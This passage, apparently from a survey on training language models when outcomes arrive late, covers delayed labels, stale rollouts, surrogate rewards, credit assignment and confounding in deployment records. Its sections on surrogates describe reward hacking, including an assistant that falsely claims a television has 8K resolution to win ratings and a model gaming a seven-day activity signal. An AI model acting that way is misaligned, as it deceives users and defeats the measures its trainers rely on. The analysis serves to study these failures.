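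The simplest remedy is to group questions by deadline and train on each group, including the questions that resolved early, only after its deadline has passed. This gives the correct 30%, but it leaves 100 known answers unused on day 30. The trainer could also ask whether the event happens within 30 days. All the answers to that question are known on day 30, with 100 yeses and 900 noes.

Online advertising offers a way to use early answers without shortening the question. Advertisers want to know which clicks lead to a purchase, called a conversion, which can come weeks later. In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), Olivier Chapelle treated a click with no purchase so far as undecided, since the customer may never buy or may not have bought yet. His method fits one model for whether a customer will eventually buy and another for how long buyers take. Li, Sha and colleagues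 (2026), in *TWICE*, write the relationship between the two as

rate within the short window = rate within the long window × share of conversions that arrive within the short window

In the example, a third of the yeses arrive by day 30, so a 30% chance of a yes within 90 days means a 10% chance of one by day 30. A trainer could apply this to a language model by multiplying the model's 90-day forecast by a third and scoring the result against what has happened by day 30. A forecast of 30% would be scored as 10%, the correct figure for that day.

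The correction depends on knowing what share of the yeses arrive by day 30. A trainer who wrongly believed it was half would teach the model to forecast 20%. The trainer couldn't detect this mistake from the day-30 results, because a few slow events can produce the same results as even fewer fast ones. The share has to be estimated from older questions.

In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) used a simulation to compare ways of handling cases whose outcomes had not yet arrived. Methods that discarded these cases or counted them as negative stopped improving at an error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the best achievable, even with 6,400 examples. Two methods that accounted for the delay reduced this gap to almost zero, but Gaikwad had given them the true distribution of waiting times, which a real trainer would have to estimate.

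### Old rollouts and a new model

If a model is updated daily and an outcome arrives after 90 days, the current model is 90 versions newer than the one that made the forecast. The stored rollout is then called stale, and the current model might never write it. The policy-gradient formula requires rollouts from the current model because it works by adjusting the probability of outputs that model produces.

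The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each rollout's contribution by the probability that the current model would write it, divided by the probability that the old model would. If the old model wrote an answer 10% of the time and the current one would write it 20% of the time, each stored copy counts double. On average, the weighted rollouts then give the same update as fresh ones.

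For long texts, these weights can become very large or very small. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the weight is a product too. If the current model gives every token a probability 5% higher than the old one did, the weight of a 200-token text is 1.05 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 17,000. If every probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. One rollout can then determine nearly the whole update while thousands of others have almost no effect.

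Two hundred tokens is also short compared with the roughly 50,000 tokens per question written by the forecasting agents trained in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026). Over 47,000 tokens, a ratio of only 1.0002 per token compounds to a weight of about 12,000.

Trainers therefore limit the weights. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) scales down a group of rollouts when its average weight exceeds a cap, and *Stale but Stable* (2026) sets tighter limits for staler data. These limits stop a few rollouts from dominating the update, but the update no longer matches what fresh rollouts would give, even on average.

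Most research on staleness concerns a much milder case, in which some computers generate rollouts while others update the model. In *Laminar* (2025), rollouts are typically fewer than three versions old. *DORA* (2026) reports that answers one version old were right 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for current ones. Hard problems take longer to answer, so their answers are more likely to overlap with an update, and the difference vanished among equally difficult problems. This suggests that slight staleness is harmless, but we can infer little from it about rollouts 90 versions old.

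The trainer can avoid staleness by leaving the model unchanged until the outcomes arrive, but this allows only about four updates a year. A better option for a predictor is the method in *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026), where one part of the system collects and saves evidence while a question is open. Once the outcome is known, the current version of the forecasting part makes new forecasts from the saved evidence, and the trainer scores them against the outcome. The rollouts are fresh, and the evidence can't contain the answer because it was saved before the outcome was known.

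The gains were modest. Training on outcome rewards raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.3 percentage points in each of two models. In a separate test, fine-tuning a model on its own successful forecasts improved its Brier score on these questions from 0.651 to 0.636 after one round and to 0.630 after a second, as the training set grew from 600 to 1,000 questions.

These questions also resolved within a day. If questions took 90 days to resolve, the model could learn an answer from other training questions that resolved in the meantime. The method also doesn't help train a model that takes actions, since a new version can't go back and offer the restaurant a different discount.

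### Labels that are out of date on arrival

Importance weighting corrects for changes in the model but not for changes in the world. The relation between a situation, an action and its outcome can change over time, which is called nonstationarity. Suppose the produce wholesaler learns on 1 April which of the restaurants that received a discount on 1 January are still ordering. If a cheaper rival opened in March, the results mostly reflect a market without that rival. They are still accurate labels for the January discounts, but they may be a poor guide to which restaurants should get a discount in April.

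The wholesaler may not notice the change for months, because the first full set of results from after the rival arrived is due in June. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on automated risk decisions, notes that such changes are most likely to go undetected during the waiting period.

Trainers face a trade-off in choosing how long to wait for results because, as Li and colleagues put it, "fresh supervision is incomplete, while complete supervision is stale". A longer wait also leaves fewer usable cases when the time for collecting data is fixed. If a company has 120 days and waits 90 days for each result, it can use only the decisions from the first 30 days.

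Gaikwad shows mathematically that a moderate wait can work better than a very short or very long one. In his simulation, a longer wait made labels more accurate but left fewer of them. The model's excess error fell from 6.8 percentage points with no wait to almost zero at the best wait, then rose again. He built both effects into the simulation, so it shows that such an optimum can exist, not that it is common. On real advertising records, where every outcome was already available, longer waits were always better. Neither test included a changing world, which would favour shorter waits.

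Li and colleagues avoid choosing a single window. Their system predicts purchases within 30 days of a click, but it updates its main model on clicks only an hour old. A separate model learns from late purchases how long buyers take and corrects for changes in the number of clicks.

On a public dataset of 15.6 million clicks, this closed 82% of the accuracy gap between a model trained on uncorrected one-hour labels and one trained on the final labels. In an eight-day experiment on Kwai, a video app owned by the researchers' employer, it raised advertising revenue by 1.9% over the company's previous system. The models in both tests are small and specialised, and they make the same kind of prediction millions of times. Questions about wars or elections provide far fewer comparable cases for learning a waiting time.

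Some developers train forecasters without waiting for outcomes. Chai and colleagues have another language model grade each stage of an agent's research against a checklist, such as whether the evidence supports a change in the forecast. The grader is not given the outcome. On 229 questions from ForecastBench, a live test, this training improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151. On 126 Polymarket questions, the trained agent scored 0.147, ahead of several much larger models but behind the market's 0.134. The comparison does not include the same agent trained on outcomes, so it does not show whether waiting for them would have worked better.

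## Can an early measurement stand in for the slow outcome?

Trainers can avoid most of the wait by basing the reward on an early measurement instead of the slow outcome. The produce wholesaler needs 90 days to learn whether a restaurant is still a customer, but after two weeks it knows how much the restaurant has ordered. Statisticians call such an early measurement a surrogate.

A good surrogate has to do more than correlate with the outcome. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) relies on a condition proposed by the statistician Ross Prentice in 1989, that knowing the treatment does not help predict the outcome once the surrogate is known. For the wholesaler, the treatment is a discount. Among otherwise similar restaurants that placed the same number of orders in the first two weeks, those with the discount must be exactly as likely to stay as those without it.

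The condition fails if the discount works partly through something early orders don't show, such as how the chef feels about going back to full price. It can fail even when the discount works only through early orders. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) attributes this second failure to hidden factors that affect both the surrogate and the outcome.

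*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives a formula for such a case. In the wholesaler's terms, suppose each early order leads to one later order, and busy restaurants order more in both periods. In past records without discounts, a restaurant with one extra early order has two extra later orders, one because of the early order and one because the restaurant is busier. A discount that adds one early order doesn't make the restaurant busier, so it adds only one later order, half the number predicted from the records.

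### The surrogate index

Athey and colleagues combine several early measurements into a single prediction, the surrogate index. They use past records that contain both the early measurements and the final outcome to fit a formula for the expected outcome given the early measurements. They then apply this formula to everyone in a new experiment that has only early measurements. The estimated long-term effect is the average prediction for the treated group minus the average for the untreated group.

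Suppose the wholesaler's records show that each extra order in the first two weeks goes with a 4-point higher chance of staying for 90 days, and each extra product category with a 3-point higher chance. In a new experiment, restaurants with a discount place 1.5 more orders on average but buy from 0.5 fewer categories. The estimated effect on retention is

4 × 1.5 + 3 × (−0.5) = 4.5 percentage points

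The wholesaler has this estimate after two weeks. A trainer could also use the formula to set the model's reward equal to each restaurant's predicted chance of staying.

The estimate is correct under three assumptions. First, nothing affects both who gets the discount and how they respond, except the characteristics the analyst adjusts for. Assigning discounts at random ensures this. Second, the early measurements meet Prentice's condition. Third, they predict retention in the new experiment in the same way as in the past records, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The analyst can't check these assumptions using the two datasets, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome.

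Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California, where researchers had already followed participants for nine years. In a randomised trial in Riverside, the programme raised average employment over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues fitted the index on data from three other locations, then tried to estimate the nine-year Riverside effect from the first few quarters of Riverside data.

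| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so the early effect was nearly double the true long-term one. The index came close to the true effect after six quarters, but after three it was a third too low, and nobody in Riverside could have known at the time that six were enough. Without assuming Prentice's condition, the six-quarter data would be compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in earlier studies.

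### A surrogate that pointed the wrong way

Survivors of a heart attack who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in the late 1980s.

The investigators first gave patients a study drug and randomised only those whose extra beats it suppressed. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 7.7% of the patients who then took encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months (56 of 730), compared with 3.0% of those on placebo (22 of 725). The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

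The drugs had suppressed extra heartbeats, the surrogate, in every patient who entered the randomised comparison. Among untreated patients, those with fewer extra beats have a lower risk of death, so a formula fitted to them would have predicted that the drugs saved lives. The drugs must also have reduced survival in some other way, by enough to outweigh any benefit from suppressing the beats. When a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, statisticians call it the surrogate paradox.

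### How often early and late results disagree

Reversals seem to be rare on online platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, most of whom did not regard reversals as a common problem. The paper also cites an analysis of 200 Netflix experiments, in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time.

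The exceptions mostly involve changes to content quality, some pricing experiments, and games that charge players aggressively, which raises revenue until the players leave. Facebook, for example, ranked posts for a random group of users without some of its quality controls, including one against clickbait. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than the comparison group's after three months.

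The Netflix analysis stopped at two months, so it could have missed later reversals. Platforms also tend to end experiments that show very large early effects, so the experiments that run long are unrepresentative. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

The size of an effect changes more often than its direction. At Pinterest, a notification badge raised daily use by 7% at first and by 2.5% later. At Pandora, the effects of changing the amount of advertising could more than double between two months and a year. This matters when the reward is a benefit minus a cost, because a discount that is profitable at the early effect size may lose money at the later one.

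The participants found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, which is the short-term version of the outcome. The wholesaler, for example, would use orders at two weeks in place of orders at 90 days. The participants mostly judged surrogates by whether they led to the same decision as the long-term outcome, so this finding is consistent with the job-training result, where early employment gave the right direction of the effect but the wrong size.

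### Combining early measurements with finished cases

Some final outcomes are often available by the time a decision is due. For example, when customers join an experiment over several weeks, the earliest have final outcomes while the rest have only early measurements. Chen used simulations to compare seven ways of estimating a treatment's effect in this situation.

When Prentice's condition held and final outcomes were available for 20% of customers, the surrogate index's typical error was about a third of the error from using those outcomes alone. But its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 68% of the time when a fifth of the treatment's effect bypassed the surrogate, and never when three-fifths did.

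A more cautious method, PPI++, uses the finished cases to correct the predictions. Suppose the index predicts a 4.5-point gain across all restaurants. Among those that have finished, it predicts 4 points but the actual gain is 3. In its simplest form, the method starts from the observed 3 points and adds the 0.5-point difference between the two predictions, giving 3.5. In Chen's simulations, its intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time, however much of the effect bypassed the surrogate. The gain in precision was smaller, though, with a typical error about 70% of that from the finished cases alone.

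This correction requires the finished cases to resemble the unfinished ones. When the treatment's effect grew during the enrolment period, the early customers did not represent the later ones well, and coverage fell to 57%.

An analyst could try to detect a bad surrogate by checking whether the two methods disagree. With 10,000 customers, this test caught the one-fifth violation in only about 14% of simulated datasets. On data from a real email experiment with 64,000 customers, the index was off by 25%, but the test detected a problem in only 11% of the trials. So a trainer who relies on a surrogate can't assume they will learn that it is bad before it has distorted many rewards.

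### Training against a surrogate

All these tests use a surrogate to measure a treatment that somebody chose for other reasons. Training is a harder test of a surrogate, because the model tries many outputs and learns to repeat those with the highest surrogate scores. Some of those outputs are good, but others score highly because the surrogate overestimates how good they are.

Suppose that each offer's surrogate score is its true value plus a random error, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. If we pick an offer at random, the average error is zero. If we instead pick the highest-scoring of many offers, we should expect half of its score's lead over the average to be error. Searching more offers tends to raise the top score, and the expected error grows with it.

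The damage can be much worse if the errors favour bad actions. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) simulated a system that chooses which of five messages to send to each user. The system was rewarded on an early signal that correlated at 0.77 with the final outcome across individual cases, but they designed the simulation so that the least effective message raised the signal most. Maximising the signal led the system to settle on that message and do 50% worse on the final outcome than choosing at random. They recommend comparing averages across messages, which immediately exposed the problem.

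Optimising for an early measurement can also stop it from predicting the slow outcome, even if it predicted that outcome well before. One participant in the workshop described a platform where activity seven days after a change predicts activity after 60 days. A team could raise the seven-day figure by sending users a notification every seven days, but the figure would then stop predicting lasting interest. A model rewarded for seven-day activity could learn to do the same, and past records would contain too few examples of this tactic to lower its score.

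Some companies therefore limit what they use a surrogate for. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath et al., 2026) describes a system at Meta that predicts how changes to a conversational assistant will affect user engagement. In 113 comparisons from later experiments, it never predicted a significant change in the wrong direction. Meta uses the system to decide which versions to test on real users and does not train the assistant to maximise the system's score. Choosing the best-scoring versions still favours those the surrogate overrates, but far less than training would, and the live experiment catches mistakes.

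Optimising a surrogate can work when the choices are narrow. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index for 18-month revenue to learn which customers to target. Sigerson and colleagues note that the resulting policy performed similarly to one trained on the true long-term outcome, although the comparison was too weak to rule out a sizeable difference. A policy trained directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. However, targeting only decides who receives an existing offer, while a language model can invent new offers that the index has never been used to score.

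### Simulated hindsight

A user's rating at the end of a conversation is also a surrogate for how the advice turns out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this surrogate is especially risky, because the rating depends on what the user expects to happen and the model can raise those expectations. For example, a shopping assistant that falsely claims a television has 8K resolution gets a good rating because the user rates it before the television arrives.

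Their remedy is to show the rater the likely consequences before the rater compares the assistant's answers. After the assistant gives its advice and the user makes a choice, a second language model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the feature the user wanted. During training, a language model also played the user and the rater, so the method required no real purchases or waiting.

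The researchers trained one version of an assistant on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings, then tested both on 200 people. Each participant wanted a product that met a particular requirement and asked the assistant about three options. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy, and again after learning whether the product met the requirement. The utility score was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

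| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Participants liked the assistant trained on immediate ratings and the one trained with hindsight almost equally until they learned the results. On average, those who used the assistant trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight training also improved truthfulness outside shopping, raising the average score on a set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50. After training on immediate ratings, the score was 0.43.

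The shopping task suits this method because the simulator only has to check a product against a list of features. To simulate whether a restaurant will stay for 90 days, it would have to predict how people behave, and those predictions would also be a surrogate. The same is true of models that predict the results of laboratory experiments. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant can't gain by misleading the simulator, because the simulator's input doesn't include what the assistant said. But the input does include what the user chose, so the assistant could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator overrates. For example, if the simulator overestimates the benefit of discounts, the assistant will learn to recommend them.

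## How is one final result traced back to the many decisions behind it?

Waiting for the true outcome avoids the errors of a surrogate measure, but it leaves the trainer with one number for a long series of decisions. The simulated produce buyer's 90 mornings, for example, yield a single profit figure. Credit assignment means working out which decisions raised or lowered the result.

The simplest approach is to give every decision in a rollout the same credit for the final result. GRPO does this by scoring the rollout as a whole, so if a quarter goes badly, a good order on day 3 gets the same blame as a disastrous one on day 40. These errors average out over enough rollouts, but the number needed can be very large. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cites a software benchmark on which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens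 per task. With so many decisions sharing one score, the effect of each is small compared with the noise from the others.

### How many outcomes a small effect takes

Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how many cases it takes to detect an effect. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give it as

n ≈ 16σ² / δ²

where n is the number of cases in each of two groups, σ² is the variance of the outcome, and δ is the true difference between the groups' averages. With this many cases, a test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none.

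Suppose a phone call to the chef on day 10 raises the chance that a restaurant stays for 90 days from 50% to 51%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is about 0.25 here. The rule gives 16 × 0.25 / 0.01² = 40,000 restaurants with the call and 40,000 without it. A wholesaler that gained 1,000 customers a quarter would need 20 years to reach that total of 80,000. If the call raised the chance to 60%, 400 restaurants per group would be enough, because detecting an effect ten times as large takes a hundredth of the cases.

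The rule also assumes the cases are independent. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a test would need 1,440 website visits per group if visits were independent, but it needs almost 4,000 because the same user makes several visits. Similarly, 90 mornings that share one profit figure are closer to one case than to 90.

Training can use a signal too weak for a statistical test to confirm, because many small updates add up. But when the noise is much larger than the signal, each update is mostly noise.

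### Discounting

One way to reduce the noise is to credit each decision mainly with what happens soon after it. Discounting does this by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps after a decision by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 per day, a result 90 days away keeps 40% of its weight, and one a year away keeps less than 3%.

Discounting slow outcomes changes what the model learns to do. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, $41 today is worth more than $100 in 90 days, so training would favour the short-sighted decisions that delayed rewards are meant to discourage. The length of a step also matters, because a factor of 0.99 per token would leave a reward with only 0.004% of its weight over 1,000 tokens. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual objective in language-model training as having no discount.

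### Predicting the result along the way

An alternative to discounting is to predict the final result at every stage and credit each decision with the change in the prediction. If the predicted profit is $5,000 before an order and $5,400 after it, the order gets $400 of credit. The predictor, called a value function or critic, is usually a second network and is trained on finished rollouts. GRPO does not use one.

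This works only if the critic can distinguish a good decision from a slightly better one, which is harder than predicting results. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained critics on mathematics problems, and the critics' predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variation in results. But when a critic had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. A critic can explain much of the variation in results just by separating hard problems from easy ones.

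Critics rank actions less accurately the further those actions are from the outcome. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested critics on simulated household tasks and online shopping. They restarted each task from the same point with different actions, ran each action several times, and compared the results with the critic's ranking. For the actions furthest from the end, the critic's accuracy approached random guessing. To address this, they had the critic also predict whether the task would eventually succeed, and used that prediction only to the extent that it beat a constant guess at the success rate. This raised success rates by up to 4.1 percentage points. But Zhang puts tasks like these at 5 to 20 turns, far fewer than a business quarter involves.

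Critic training can also include hidden discounting. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) describes a setting in a standard algorithm that shrinks the final reward a little at every token on the way back. In long chains of reasoning, almost none of the reward reaches the early tokens unless trainers turn the shrinkage off.

### Redistributing the reward

A trainer can also split the final reward among the steps that contributed to it. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) train a network on finished episodes to predict the total reward from the events so far, then give each step the change in that prediction as its reward. They prove that the best policy stays the same if the portions always add up to the original reward and there is no discounting. A poor split therefore slows learning but doesn't change which policy is best. Even an equal split among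 all steps, one of the methods listed in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), adds up to the original reward.

Credit is easily assigned to the wrong decision. Suppose short deliveries on day 10 lead a restaurant to cut its orders on day 40. If the network hasn't learned to connect the two, its prediction drops on day 40, and the drop is attributed to whatever the buyer did that morning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe a related problem, "explaining away", in which a later situation already reveals the result, so the network can predict it without using the earlier action that caused it.

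Some newer methods have a language model read the record of a finished episode and judge each step. Zhang points out that the model cannot tell from the outcome alone whether a step contributed to the result or was merely followed by good luck.

### Restarting from a saved point

Restarting replaces these predictions with actual results. The trainer restores the situation just before a decision, tries different actions, runs each to the end several times and compares the average results. Zhang shows that this gives an unbiased estimate of the decision's effect if the branches start from exactly the same state and follow the same procedure afterwards. The effect always depends on which alternative the decision is compared with and on what the model does next. For example, ordering a lot of lettuce may be a good decision only if the buyer marks down the surplus two days later.

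Restarting a mathematical solution partway through is easy because the text so far contains practically everything needed to continue. Kazemnejad and colleagues ran nine continuations from each step of a solution. Each update took longer, but their method reached the critic-based method's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

Saving and restoring an agent's work requires more care in software tasks. *SPROUT* (2026) describes a system that saves the agent's files and conversation after each turn, and forbids background processes so that the copy includes everything important. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) restores code repositories, runs alternatives to selected decisions, and scores the original decisions against them.

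### A wholesaler that can restart

Bansal and colleagues at Oro AI built SMB Bench, a simulated wholesaler that can restart from any morning of its 90-day quarter. It contains six businesses, each in three versions that look identical to the buyer on the first morning. In the normal version, short deliveries don't affect later orders. In the customer-loss version, a restaurant that receives 10% less than it ordered for three weeks cuts its orders by two-thirds. The supplier-shock version adds a cheap supplier that becomes unreliable from day 21. The buyer can avoid short deliveries by buying emergency stock at about two and a half times the wholesale price.

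Sixteen models played 859 scored quarters, and only three of them beat a fixed buying rule on average. The rule estimates demand from the last 14 days and orders enough from the cheapest supplier to cover it, plus a small buffer. It earned $6,412 a quarter. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, earned $7,749, and a script based on expert practice earned $10,795.

The researchers then searched the notes and reasoning of nine models for signs of credit assignment. They examined 323 quarters in which short deliveries could shrink later orders. In 69 of these, the model wrote that its own shortfalls had caused orders to fall. In 12 of those 69, it also extended protection to all six customers within three mornings. Grok 4.7 recorded the link in 26 quarters but never acted on it that quickly.

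These counts may understate what the models can do, because a model that protects its customers from the start has little to discover. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, had full protection by day 14 of every customer-loss quarter. But a model that learned from its losses should extend protection more in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones, and after day 14 none of the 15 models compared did so by a statistically clear margin.

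Restarts also let the researchers measure how much a business lost when a model failed to act on its own conclusions. In 50 cases after serious shortages, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol wrote that it should stock more of a product, but it increased orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed these cases and placed the orders the model had noted, the quarter's result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. Models also struggle in other simulated businesses. In *MerchantBench*, which simulates an online shop for 365 days, even the latest models fell well short of human participants.

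### Training from saved mornings

Bansal and colleagues used the same restarts to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights. They took quarters that leading models had already played, picked a morning between day 60 and day 85, and had Qwen play the rest of the quarter four times. Each attempt earned 1 if it ended with more profit than the original run and 0 otherwise. The history before that morning and the chance events after it were the same in every attempt, so neither could explain a difference in profit.

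If one attempt in four wins, it gets an advantage of +3 and the others get −1. If all four win or all four lose, there is no signal, as happened on 8 of the 16 mornings used. All the decisions within an attempt still share one score, so the method reduces the number of mornings behind each score from 90 to between 5 and 30 but does not distinguish the effects of those mornings from one another.

A reward measured in dollars worked worse than a one-bit reward, even though the one-bit reward ignores the size of a win. A crashed attempt counted as a loss of about $65,000, which made the other attempts from that morning look excellent even when they trailed the original run by more than $3,000. From the same starting mornings, the share of attempts that reached the end of the quarter fell to 69% with the dollar reward, compared with 94% with the one-bit reward. The two versions also calculated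 advantages differently, so the reward may not be the only cause.

The researchers had less success with two simpler methods. Rewarding individual decisions about restocking onions raised the score for those decisions but lowered the quarter's profit, because products share delivery trucks, storage and cash. They also trained a related model, Qwen3.6-35B, to copy 65,235 tool calls from 44 of the most profitable runs. It became much better at predicting the next call, but 17 of its 24 test runs from day 60 ended early after errors, and none beat the original run. One plausible reason is that the transcripts contained the leading models' actions but not the private reasoning behind them.

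The researchers updated Qwen3.8 only four times, using saved mornings, then tested it on a business they had not used in training or development. The trained and untrained versions received the same instructions and played 12 quarters each.

| Result on the unseen business | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Times protection was switched off, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
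| Quarters that lost over $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

Training made the model more consistent, but the profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. With this much variation between quarters, reliably detecting a gain of that size would take about 56 quarters per version under the sample-size rule. The trained model still lost money, partly because it spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency stock, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra.

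Better instructions seem to have helped more than training. On the business used for development, revised instructions turned the untrained model's average loss of $8,599 into a profit of $1,216, partly because fewer runs ended early. Training added $1,203, though that gain is uncertain. The researchers had worked out some of the new rules, such as protecting every customer from the first day, from the records of other businesses, so people did part of the credit assignment.

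### Why a real business is harder

A real wholesaler can't go back to day 60. The restaurants remember the missed deliveries, and the weather and competitors' prices won't repeat. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) cautions that even for software agents, restoring a complete browser session does not guarantee the same future when outside services are involved.

Without restarts, the trainer has only records of what happened, and may not be able to tell from them whether a decision helped or did harm. Zhang proves this with a small example that also works for the wholesaler. Suppose half the restaurants are in financial trouble. The sales manager knows which ones and gives discounts to all of them and no others, but the trouble isn't recorded. Every restaurant stays. Perhaps the troubled half would have left without a discount, while the other half would have stayed either way.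 Or perhaps the troubled half would have stayed anyway, and a discount would have driven the others away by making them doubt the quality. The average effect of a discount on retention is +50 percentage points in the first case and −50 in the second, yet the records are identical.

A trainer could build a simulator of the business and restart that instead, but would first need to know effects such as how many future orders the business loses after a short delivery. In SMB Bench, the researchers specified that number. In a simulator of a real business, any mistakes in these effects would mislead the model, as with simulated hindsight. *CEO-Bench* (2026), a simulated start-up, runs on fixed rules because the language model that played the supplier in an earlier simulation could reward unrealistic promises. A real wholesaler could instead randomly vary how it treats similar customers and compare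 the results, but detecting small effects would again take tens of thousands of cases.

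## How can anyone tell whether the model's output caused the outcome?

When a restaurant that received a discount is still ordering 90 days later, it may have stayed because of the discount or regardless of it. Statisticians describe the two possibilities with potential outcomes. Each restaurant has one outcome that would follow a discount and another that would follow no discount, and the effect of the discount is the difference:

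effect = Y(discount) − Y(no discount)

Y is 1 if the restaurant stays and 0 if it leaves. The effect of a discount is 1 for a restaurant that would stay only with a discount, 0 for one that would do the same either way, and −1 for one that a discount would drive away. Nobody can observe the same restaurant both with and without a discount. With enough restaurants, the wholesaler can estimate the average effect, but only if those that received a discount were otherwise just as likely to stay as those that did not.

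This matters for advisers and actors, since training reinforces whatever outputs tend to precede good outcomes, whether or not they caused them.

### A helpful tool that looks harmful

In this invented set of 2,000 customer problems, staff used an AI assistant for half:

| Problems solved | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Easy cases | 180 of 200 (90%) | 680 of 800 (85%) |
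| All cases | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

The success rate is higher with AI for both hard and easy cases, but 24 points lower overall, because staff used the assistant mostly on hard cases. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Half of the 2,000 cases are hard. If difficulty is the only confounder, staff would solve (40% + 90%) / 2 = 65% of all cases by always using AI and (30% + 85%) / 2 = 57.5% by never using it. The assistant's average effect would then be a gain of 7.5 points.

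Suppose a model learns from these records when to call the assistant, with a reward of 1 for each solved problem, and the records omit difficulty. The average reward is 0.62, so calling the assistant has an average advantage of −0.12 and not calling it has +0.12. The model would learn never to call it, and would solve 150 fewer problems out of 2,000 than if it always called it. If the records included difficulty and each difficulty level had its own baseline, calling the assistant would have an advantage of +0.02 on hard problems and +0.04 on easy ones, so the model would learn to call it on both.

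The same problem can distort comparisons between differently worded answers. If long, careful answers go mostly to difficult questions, short, careless ones will look more successful in the records.

### What deployment records leave out

Requests can differ in topic as well as difficulty. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot with many users who ask about homework. If these users receive more factual answers and also use the chatbot more, facts will appear to increase use, even if adding them to answers about relationships would not. Users may also choose which model to ask. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes readers who like concise summaries, pick a model known for them, and then rate its summaries highly.

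People also decide whether to follow advice. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study at the online retailer Alibaba, found that the customer-service agents with the lowest past ratings used AI suggestions in 39.3% of chats, compared with 18.3% for those with the highest. A simple comparison of chats with and without AI would therefore partly compare weaker agents with stronger ones. At the wholesaler, the managers who follow the model's advice may also be the ones who phone the chef every week, so the effect of the calls could be mistaken for an effect of the advice.

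Many outcomes are never recorded. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of one coding assistant clicked thumbs up or down on only about 0.6% of its responses. Suppose 800 of 1,000 conversations go well, and 1% of satisfied users leave feedback but 5% of dissatisfied users do. The company receives 8 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, so the success rate appears to be 44% when it is actually 80%.

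*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes weighting each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the feedback. This helps if, for example, people comment more on billing than on deliveries. But it assumes that within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to respond. If the 1% and 5% response rates held within every topic, the weighting would not correct for the difference between them.

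Platform data also leave out people who never use the product. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares research based only on AI platforms' data to studying the effects of smoking using only people who buy cigarettes. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) reweighted platform data to match the actual workforce, which shrank estimates of the relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and employment by 42% to 93%. Switching to another platform's data reversed the sign of several estimates.

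### Randomising the output

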